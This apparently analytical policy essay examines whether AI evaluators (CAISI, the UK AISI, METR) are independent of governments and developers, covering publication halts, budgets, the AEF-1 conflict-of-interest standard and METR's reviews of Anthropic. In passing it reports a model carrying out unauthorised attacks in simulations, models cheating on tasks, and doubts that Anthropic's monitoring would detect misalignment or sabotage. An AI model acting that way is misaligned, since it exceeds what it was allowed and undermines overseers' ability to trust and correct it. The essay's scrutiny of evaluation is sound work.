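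Members of both parties objected. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, because its findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. On 13 August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna objected to a different omission. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) pointed out in his letter that the administration's own Action Plan had asked for this information.

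CAISI's reports fit the complaint. CAISI found an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, and listed this among its key findings. Its key findings on GLM-5.2 cover capabilities, safeguards and security, but not censorship. The report on Kimi K3 was a preliminary test of cyber abilities, so its purpose was narrower.

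This is the closest thing on record to a muted finding at CAISI. But censorship is an odd subject for the administration to suppress, because it embarrasses China rather than an American developer. Officials may have wanted to avoid offending Beijing, or CAISI may have had too few staff to run the tests, but no public evidence supports either explanation.

### Moving closer to the White House

On 29 September, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI then got its second new name in 16 months. This renaming matters much less than the first, because the opening sentence of CAISI's mission is unchanged since 2025 except that "SI" has replaced "AI".

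A change in whom CAISI's staff answer to could matter a great deal. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information on 12 October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. Lutnick had reportedly invited both Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI about six months earlier.

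The Associated Press reported in November, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, that the White House arrangement was informal. An informal arrangement is harder to check, because Kratsios and Lutnick could each say that the other was responsible. If Kratsios had legal charge of CAISI, Congress could ask him what he had told its staff to do.

Neither of the new supervisors is neutral about CAISI's work. Cairncross helped order the publication halt. At a congressional hearing, Kratsios celebrated the replacement of the old safety institute with CAISI, according to ArcaMax.

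Supporters of the move have a serious argument. They told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The best evidence for this is that CAISI had little to do with the government's drastic action against an American developer in June 2026. On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to stop foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reported that the company disabled access to both.

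CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent had worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the financial sector and had also clashed with Cairncross.

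A tester in those meetings could at least have told the others what the model could do. That would help, because test results do little good if the people in charge don't use them. But the officials would also influence the testers. Staff who spend their days with Cairncross and Kratsios will learn which findings cause trouble, and the head of a unit with $10 million a year and no legal protection has good reason to avoid it.

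Critics fear that officials will alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that any official altered a finding. The halt kept assessments from the public, which is serious but different from changing their contents.

A comparison with AISI's results gives some reassurance that the White House hasn't pressed CAISI to exaggerate America's lead over China. If it had, CAISI's estimates should show a bigger gap than AISI's. CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber abilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about four months earlier. In July, AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. CAISI's figure is at the low end of that range, so it doesn't look inflated. However, the two institutes share methods and ran the Kimi K3 tests together, so their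 agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators would be. The comparison also can't be used to check CAISI's unpublished work on American models.

### AISI and the department that wants investment

AISI's ties to government are close as well. The AI Security Institute lists "backing from No. 10", the prime minister's office, among its resources.

AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has two aims that can conflict. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a government trying to use AI for economic growth and better public services while also reducing its risks. In a statement on AISI's trends report, quoted by the technology journalist Greenberg, the government promised to unlock AI's "benefits for growth" while keeping "trust and safety front and centre".

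The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with developers whose models AISI tests. In February 2025, on the day it renamed AISI, it announced one with Anthropic on using AI in public services and the economy. An agreement with OpenAI followed in July 2025, covering possible investment in British data centres as well as cooperation with AISI. Both are non-binding statements of intent. They matter because an AISI finding that embarrasses a company could also embarrass a minister who has publicly associated with it.

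AISI's agreements, including those with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, cover research and testing. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft says it expects its work with the British and American governments to help build "public trust and confidence in advanced AI systems". A developer that sells AI benefits from this trust whether or not AISI's tests justify it.

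AISI can't compel developers to hand over models, which gives ministers a reason to keep them happy beyond wanting their investment. On 8 July 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system in evidence to Parliament, noting that AISI already gets access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (August 2026), he also said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Mandatory testing therefore remains possible, but the government hasn't committed to it.

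The three developers Narayan named are among the most important, but they don't include Meta or xAI. A voluntary system is weakest when a developer decides not to take part, and the cooperation Narayan cited from other developers doesn't fix that.

AISI describes its director, Adam Beaumont, as interim. Beaumont was the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and took the post in September 2025. His experience at GCHQ doesn't tie him to a developer, but it may make him more comfortable with secrecy than an academic would be. Britain has had no equivalent of Burns's removal. British civil servants normally keep their jobs when ministers change, which should make it harder to dismiss an AISI official for having worked at an unpopular company.

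Ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name without asking Parliament. Five months earlier, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with contributors from industry, universities and civil society, had advised against framing AISI's role solely in terms of national security. AISI's research remains broader than its new name implies, and still covers whether models behave as intended, how they influence people's views, and how society can adapt to them.

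AISI has no published rule on whether a minister may stop or delay one of its reports, so the best available evidence is what it continues to publish. During the American halt it released several unflattering results about American models, including a September finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Ministers' agreement with OpenAI did not stop AISI from publishing that finding. But outsiders can't know what AISI decided not to publish, and its freedom to publish depends on ministers continuing to allow it.

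Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a developer from releasing a model, but AISI has more outlets for a bad finding. Transformer reports that AISI contributes to the work of regulators, partners with other agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and appears to have more influence across government than CAISI. It also found that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI, because developers choose what goes into a system card and some of CAISI's work is classified.

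### Why the budget comparisons differ

The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reported that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. Both figures are reasonable, and they differ because Transformer included a loan. The Associated Press counted only the $10 million a year that CAISI gets from Congress. Transformer added $10 million that CAISI is borrowing over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. With the loan, CAISI's 2026 total is about $15 million.

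AISI's £66 million is roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, which is 8.8 times CAISI's regular budget and 5.9 times its budget with the loan. The budget with the loan is a better guide to how many tests CAISI can run this year, but the regular budget is a better guide to its financial security because the loan will run out.

Neither ratio measures testing capacity very precisely. AISI also funds outside researchers with more than £15 million in grants, and if this comes from the same £66 million, it has less left for its own tests. But it also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Transformer's estimate that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff may be a better measure.

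The British funding is also more predictable. The Tony Blair Institute reported in 2024 that the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade, and AISI refers to long-term funding commitments. A later government could reverse these, but staff can at least plan three-year projects, and they don't have to wonder whether one embarrassing report will affect next year's funding.

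| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Commerce Department, through NIST | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Annual money | $10m, or about $15m in 2026 with the loan | £66m |
| Head | Acting since July 2026, after the White House forced out a director in April | Interim since September 2025 |
| Publication | Officials halted reports on model reviews in June 2026, but reports on Chinese models continue | No published rule on who can stop a report, and reports on American models continue |
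| Statute protecting the mission | None | None |
| After a bad finding | Other officials decide, and may ignore CAISI's results | AISI can advise developers, regulators and security agencies, but can't block a release |

### Proposals to give the institutes legal protection

People who disagree about much else support writing CAISI into law. In March 2026, three weeks before Burns's removal, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, called on Congress to increase CAISI's funding. The think tank also wanted to protect CAISI's mission from "political turnover". In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Schiff, a Democrat, argued that a rigorous and predictable process for evaluating frontier models needs a basis in statute.

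OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The request may be sincere, and a better-funded tester would probably find more problems in OpenAI's models. But CAISI is officially industry's point of contact, and a developer might well prefer one strong, friendly federal agency to many separate state regulators. OpenAI's support is a reason to read the details of any bill to strengthen CAISI, though it isn't evidence against doing so.

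Two bills would affect CAISI. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put CAISI's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House science committee considered it in late June. Supporters wanted more money, but a House rule prevented them from exceeding a ceiling set by another committee. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House discussion draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. According to Transformer, it would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and make it responsible for licensing private auditors. Most Democrats opposed a provision limiting state AI laws, and their opposition left the draft little chance of passing in the current Congress. Even if it passed, Congress would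 have to vote separately to provide the $100 million, because an authorisation only permits the spending.

Each change can be judged by which of the events since June 2025 it would have prevented. A law setting out CAISI's duties would have made it much harder for Lutnick to rewrite its mission by announcement. It wouldn't have kept Burns in his job unless it also gave the director a fixed term and limited the grounds for dismissal. To prevent the publication halt, it would also have needed a duty to publish, perhaps with exceptions for dangerous details and a requirement to tell Congress when officials used those exceptions. Transformer argues that putting CAISI into law would at least help to insulate it from political influence. That seems right, but a bill that mainly preserves its current functions would still let officials dismiss the director and halt publication, the two most damaging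 forms of interference.

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department because it exists to promote economic growth. The alternatives have competing interests too. The Energy Department has national security expertise but also a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Pentagon buys AI and has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, so few people would trust its evaluation of a Claude model. The State Department has less obvious commercial ties, but it would have diplomatic reasons to care what CAISI publishes on China.

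Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, doesn't expect CAISI to leave NIST soon. NIST may be one of the better places for it, since NIST's reputation depends on accurate measurement. The trouble in 2026 came mostly from officials above NIST.

In Britain, the main proposal is to turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but don't run from day to day. Media reports in 2024 indicated that the government planned to do this in an AI bill. The Tony Blair Institute's paper supported the plan and wanted AISI to have a statutory basis, operational freedom and "limited political control". As a warning, it cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government had meant to make independent but never did. The paper argued that this had made the centre less effective. It suggested the National Data Guardian as a model, because the Guardian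 has statutory independence from the health department and gives guidance without acting as a regulator.

Ritchie and colleagues noted in July 2025 that the government elected the year before had promised legislation on advanced AI but had not yet delivered it. Narayan's evidence a year later contained no firm commitment, and there is still no bill.

Arm's-length status would make it harder for a minister to rename AISI, redirect it or stop a report, but the government would still control its budget. In its paper, the Tony Blair Institute also saw a strong case for exploring industry contributions to the cost of testing, as in other regulated sectors. A compulsory levy on all large developers would be fairly safe, because no company could withhold its share after a bad report. Voluntary contributions would make AISI dependent on developers, which public funding avoids.

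The paper opposed making AISI a regulator, because developers might stop sharing information freely with a body that could punish them. Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. These ideas are compatible if the regulator is separate from AISI. Parliament could require developers to submit their models to AISI for testing, let AISI publish its findings, and let the regulator decide whether to delay a release.

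## Testing a declaration of independence against a standard

No law defines independence for private evaluators either, so some of them have written their own standard. The AI Evaluator Forum issued this standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce. An evaluator that uses it answers a checklist about each evaluation, and METR publishes its answers with its reports. The answers are the evaluator's own account of itself, not the result of an inspection, and how much reassurance they provide depends on the exact questions.

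### What AEF-1 requires

The provisions on independence are in the standard's second part:

- Control (2.2): the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Policy (2.3): the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
- Disclosure (2.4): the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
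- Equity (2.4(3)): the disclosures must include any ownership stake that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator.
- Employment (2.4(5)): the evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation simultaneously works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Only the first of these prohibits a relationship, while the others mostly require the evaluator to disclose it. A tester married to the developer's chief executive could satisfy 2.4 by disclosing the marriage. When an evaluator states that it followed AEF-1, readers still need to check its disclosures, because an evaluator can comply and still have such relationships.

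The general sentence in 2.4 is also much broader than the numbered questions under it. It covers any potential conflict, while the employment question covers only people with two current jobs. People filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it, so even an evaluator who means to be honest can easily omit a conflict that fits none of them.

A credible evaluation requires more than independence from the developer's money and staff. In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum offers AEF-1 as one example of the terms it wants. It also asks that evaluators get access equivalent to that of a developer's own risk assessors, and that redactions be narrow and time-limited.

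The letter links to three early adopters, all of them evaluators: Transluce, in an evaluation of how models behave on mental health; METR, in its Frontier Risk Report; and SecureBio, in its principles. Transluce has to answer questions set by a body it chairs, though this doesn't make the standard bad.

Nobody outside the evaluators appears to verify their checklist answers. The Forum wants conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would provide accreditation and funding, because it says safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. That is overstated, since CAISI needed no company's permission to test GLM-5.2. But an accreditor with the power to inspect contracts and correspondence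 could check whether a "No" on the checklist was true, which readers can't do.

### METR's test for conflicts

METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its test for a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less, which is a better question than any on the AEF-1 checklist.

The test does not list specific relationships, so it can cover a job offer, an old friendship or a quarrel with a former boss. It is also very close to the definition of independence in appearance. The word "materially" excludes trivial contacts that few readers would care about, such as an evaluator once having lunch at Anthropic's office.

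The standard's weak point is that METR's own staff apply it. They have to imagine how an outsider would judge them, and they work in surroundings that an outsider might find odd. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. People who share a workplace with those they assess may sincerely think that a reasonable person wouldn't object.

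Gyges compares METR with accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to stop assessing Anthropic altogether under that standard. That may be too strong, since METR could keep the staff with the closest ties off those assessments. METR could also test how well its staff predict outsiders' judgments by showing some anonymised conflicts to actual outsiders, such as retired auditors, and comparing the answers.

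### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a good case for trying both the checklist and the test, because METR disclosed a lot about how it worked. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI doing the research.

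The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use inside the company.

METR called this access "unprecedented", as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic also provided the unusually large amount of data that METR saw.

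METR's main estimate, published on 5 November, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

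When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training.

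Outsiders can check only some of the reasoning behind these important findings. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

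METR had better terms with Anthropic than OpenAI set for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The hidden material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

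METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions are therefore a bigger problem than if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, because a reader has to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

### The checklist and the disclosures beyond it

METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The table sets that answer beside what the public facts imply for the other AEF-1 provisions on independence.

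| AEF-1 provision | METR's assessment of Anthropic | What a reader still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the developer | Anthropic paid METR nothing and can't own shares in a non-profit | How much the free tokens are worth, and who set the scope |
| Published conflict policy | METR has one | How strictly METR applied it |
| Stake held by a competitor | No company can own shares in METR | What METR's donors own |
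| Simultaneous employment | "No" | Whether anyone had recently left Anthropic or might join it |
| Other potential conflicts | METR disclosed one evaluator's talks with Anthropic about a job | Whether the talks affected the work |

The last and most striking disclosure is that one evaluator on the team discussed a job with Anthropic, got an offer, and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the evaluator's work. The "No" on simultaneous employment was accurate throughout, since talking to a company about a job is different from working there.

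METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped part of the assessment midway, a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, though it presumably knew its own figures. The check matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on 12 September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The control provision in AEF-1 doesn't obviously cover dropping a check, because a company can narrow an evaluation without controlling the evaluator.

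The estimate of a doubled pace is not good evidence that the job talks led to leniency, or that the assessment was tough, because it is hard to know which result Anthropic would have wanted. Evidence of rapid progress might attract investors just before a share sale, and it supports Amodei's case for slowing down, but it could also alarm regulators.

In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would have had good reason to leave out the second finding.

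The estimate also seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, now on METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations shaped its estimate. But Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in recent system cards, so METR used the developer's data and reached an estimate closer to the developer's view than to its own staff's. The data may well have justified that estimate, but only people who saw the redacted evidence can judge.

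### Five gaps in AEF-1

The AEF-1 checklist has no specific prompt about the job talks, which is one of the gaps that Bak-Coleman identified on 3 December 2026. He describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then assesses that company with money from their father's charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a much better-paid job at the company, and he writes a favourable report. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt on the checklist would catch any of this. The general duty in 2.4 would cover all of it, if the evaluator took that duty seriously.

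The clearest gap in the declaration is recent jobs and pending offers. The employment question covers only current work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "No". The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Bak-Coleman has never read a conflict-of-interest policy without a period like this.

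Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job there. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Neither case shows that these ties changed a finding. But PNAS's rule requires only disclosure, which would have taken each evaluator about one sentence.

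A 48-month window would catch former employees and consultants, but it would miss talks about a future job unless the policy also counted a possible job as an interest. Those talks are arguably the more serious conflict. The credit analysts who inflated ratings did so before they moved to the companies they were rating, when a checklist like AEF-1's would have shown no conflict.

The second gap is control by a competitor. The control provision applies only to the developer whose model is being evaluated, so OpenAI could in theory control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaching the provision. The evaluator would have to disclose any equity OpenAI held in it, but could still do the evaluation. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI and has taken investment from Anthropic, though nobody has shown that Anthropic controls it.

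Medicine has a stricter rule. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one addressed in the guideline. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. AEF-1's employment question already includes direct competitors, so simply adding the same words to its control provision would close most of the gap.

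Family and friends are harder to cover. AEF-1 appears to cover only shares that a spouse or dependant owns directly, which would leave out the sister in Bak-Coleman's story. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) is stricter about research agreements with outside partners. It bars employees from having a substantial role, even as advisers, if they know that a near relative holds a significant financial interest.

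Even that rule might miss the Hugging Face investigator's marriage, since the spouse's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board isn't a shareholding. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) defines a conflict more widely, as any situation in which "financial or other personal considerations" could compromise a researcher's judgement, but it requires only financial conflicts to be avoided or mitigated. Universities evidently recognise that a marriage or friendship can influence judgement, but find it harder to write a rule about it. METR's outsider test handles such cases better than any of these policies, if its staff apply it honestly.

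The fourth gap is the hope of future access. No questionnaire could close it, because every evaluator that wants to be invited back has this interest and would give the same answer. METR did at least note that its willingness to criticise Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Lastly, evaluators do not have to disclose whether their donors hold stakes in AI companies. Transluce voluntarily publishes figures on donations from developers' employees, which shows that an evaluator can disclose more than it has to. Full disclosure of donors' stakes would be difficult, because an evaluator may not know what a foundation or a wealthy supporter has invested in. It could still ask its largest donors and publish which of them declined to say.

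Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors needs roughly one. That comparison is a bit unfair, since a journal's policy covers authors' interests and AEF-1 covers the operating conditions of an evaluation. He has a stronger point about its sources, since nearly all of the 39 references are specific to AI and about a third are self-citations. Medical journals and research bodies have long dealt with conflicts of interest, and the Forum could have copied PNAS's window and the cardiologists' rule on competitors almost word for word.

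The gaps show that a captured evaluator could pass the checklist, but they aren't enough to support his conclusion that AEF-1 covers up "clearly captured evaluations".

### What the job talks show about disclosure

The public knows about the job talks because METR disclosed them. A less candid evaluator could have given the same truthful "No" without mentioning any talks, so the AEF-1 employment question can't help a reader tell a careful evaluator from a secretive one. METR's disclosures beyond the checklist are much better evidence of its good faith than the checklist itself.

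Candour can also expose an evaluator to criticism. Bak-Coleman's first example of the employment gap comes from METR's own disclosures, and his entry leaves out that the evaluator declined the offer and that a colleague reviewed the work. Other evaluators may notice that METR drew more criticism by disclosing the talks than it would have by keeping quiet. A specific question about job talks would reduce this problem, because every evaluator would have to answer it honestly or lie.

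The two facts that Bak-Coleman left out make the conflict less serious, but they don't remove it. Someone who turns down a job has no future salary to protect. Before deciding, though, they may have wanted the job while making dozens of small choices about which data to request and how hard to press in an interview. How much the colleague's review helped depends on what it covered. Rerunning an analysis from the raw data can catch a biased choice that reading the finished draft would miss, but neither can recover information that nobody asked for.

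Normally a reader who learns of a conflict of interest can check the work more closely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence needed to do so. The person with the conflict and the colleague who reviewed the work could see material that the public can't. Readers therefore have to trust METR both to have handled the conflict well and to have interpreted the hidden evidence correctly, and each is harder to accept because of the other.

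METR could have taken the evaluator off the project when the job talks began. That would have been a real loss for a team equivalent to two and a half people, and a replacement would have needed time to learn Anthropic's systems. The cardiologists' rule suggests a compromise, in which the evaluator keeps contributing technical knowledge but has no say in the conclusions. Anthropic could also have helped by not discussing a job with someone who was assessing the company. One of its own criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A company that takes this seriously could easily promise not to recruit evaluators until their report is out.

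Neither the Forum nor METR seems to have published a reply to Bak-Coleman by 5 December, two days after his second essay. People involved in the Forum had contacted him after the first essay and pointed him to AEF-1. They could fairly answer that the standard sets only minimum conditions and that its general duty to disclose already covers all his examples. If so, the checklist should end with an open question reflecting that duty. METR's outsider test would work well as that question, because an evaluator with a job offer from the developer would find it hard to leave the answer blank.

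## Whether the fear of losing access softens findings

Every evaluator that wants another invitation has a reason not to upset the developer, and METR has acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its own future access. This doesn't show that METR or anyone else has softened a finding. One way to investigate is to look at how developers responded when evaluators that depended on them published something harsh about them, which happened several times in 2026. A developer's choice of evaluators could also bias public findings, even if no evaluator ever gave in to pressure.

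### How access could bias what the public reads

As an example with hypothetical numbers, suppose an evaluator values access to one developer's models at 10 units a year and expects to need it for another five years, for a total of 50 units. The chance that the developer ends the relationship is 5% after a mild report and 25% after a harsh one. The harsh report therefore raises the evaluator's expected loss by 20% of 50 units, or 10 units, which is equivalent to a year of access.

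The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the evaluator expected only one more year of access, its loss from the harsh report would be 2 units. If it worked with four developers and all of them reacted alike, the loss would be 40. If dropping a critic would embarrass the developer so much that a harsh report raised the chance of being dropped only to 10%, the loss would fall to 2.5. This last case assumes the evaluator can tell the public it was dropped, which a strict confidentiality clause could prevent.

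The calculation also leaves out what an evaluator gains from being harsh. Donors, governments and readers will eventually lose interest in an evaluator that never finds anything wrong. A developer may even want a tough evaluator, since its approval is worth more. These gains could outweigh the loss of 10 units.

Even an unselfish evaluator can feel pressure to soften its findings, because it may sincerely believe that five more years of access to a company will do more good than one blunt paragraph. The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face disclosed a similar concern about future invitations. I find this motive more worrying than greed because a conscientious person can act on it without feeling compromised.

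A developer's choice of who gets access can also bias the public record, even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten evaluators rate the same danger, each giving a different whole number from 1 to 10, for an average of 5.5. The developer then invites back only the five who gave the lowest ratings, which average 3. Even though no evaluator has changed their mind, readers who see only the next round of reports will think the danger is little more than half as large as the full group thought.

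A developer might soften evaluators' findings without intending to, by preferring evaluators who seem well informed and easy to work with. People tend to find a critic better informed when the critic agrees with them.

This effect, called selection, requires lasting differences between evaluators. If the five mild evaluators were mild only because of the tasks they happened to try, their next ratings would average about 5.5 again. If they were mild because of their methods or their beliefs about AI, the average would stay at 3. Lasting differences seem likely, because evaluators' methods leave much room for judgement. For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating.

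Most rules about independence do nothing to prevent selection. Full disclosure, complete editorial control and a ban on fees would all leave the average at 3. Selection is limited at present mostly because developers don't have ten established evaluators to choose from, and because people would notice if a developer dropped METR. As the field grows, developers will be able to replace a critic more quietly.

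### Anthropic's response to METR's reviews

METR assessed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026, so outsiders can see what followed each round of criticism. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version it received on 3 March, and published both reviews with an appendix on how they differed.

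METR published another pair of reviews in May, on whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low, but METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR objected to the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an internal survey on how people used the model, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

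METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of what people had learned since the model's release, including the results of METR's own tests and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

These paired reviews are unusually useful for investigating capture because they come close to drafts from before and after the developer responded. METR's original review covers Anthropic's report as first written, and its updated review covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends that readers use the original. Readers can't tell from the pair whether METR toned down its text before publishing either review. But the reviews suggest that Anthropic responded to the criticism by planning to improve its report, which is what one would want.

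Access continued after the May review. On 9 June, METR (2026) published a summary of its quick pre-deployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an ordinary programming interface, and Anthropic supplied a little additional information. The tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR thought the model was likely unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, and said that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

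If this thin access was a punishment for May, it was brief, because two months later METR's staff began eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic with far more information than before. METR's summary also gives no sign that Anthropic had refused any of METR's requests, although evaluators don't always report refusals.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their wording, published in October, was the harshest: they called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They weren't confident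 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review and to redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and none of their conclusions changed during the publication review. They made minor edits to wording and improved some of their methodology in response to Anthropic's comments.

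Anthropic could have vetoed a review this critical and didn't, which is fairly good evidence about how it behaved in October 2026. But it had reasons for restraint, because its chief executive had publicly named METR in September as the sort of evaluator that AI companies should let inside, and blocking METR's review a month later would have looked terrible if anyone had found out.

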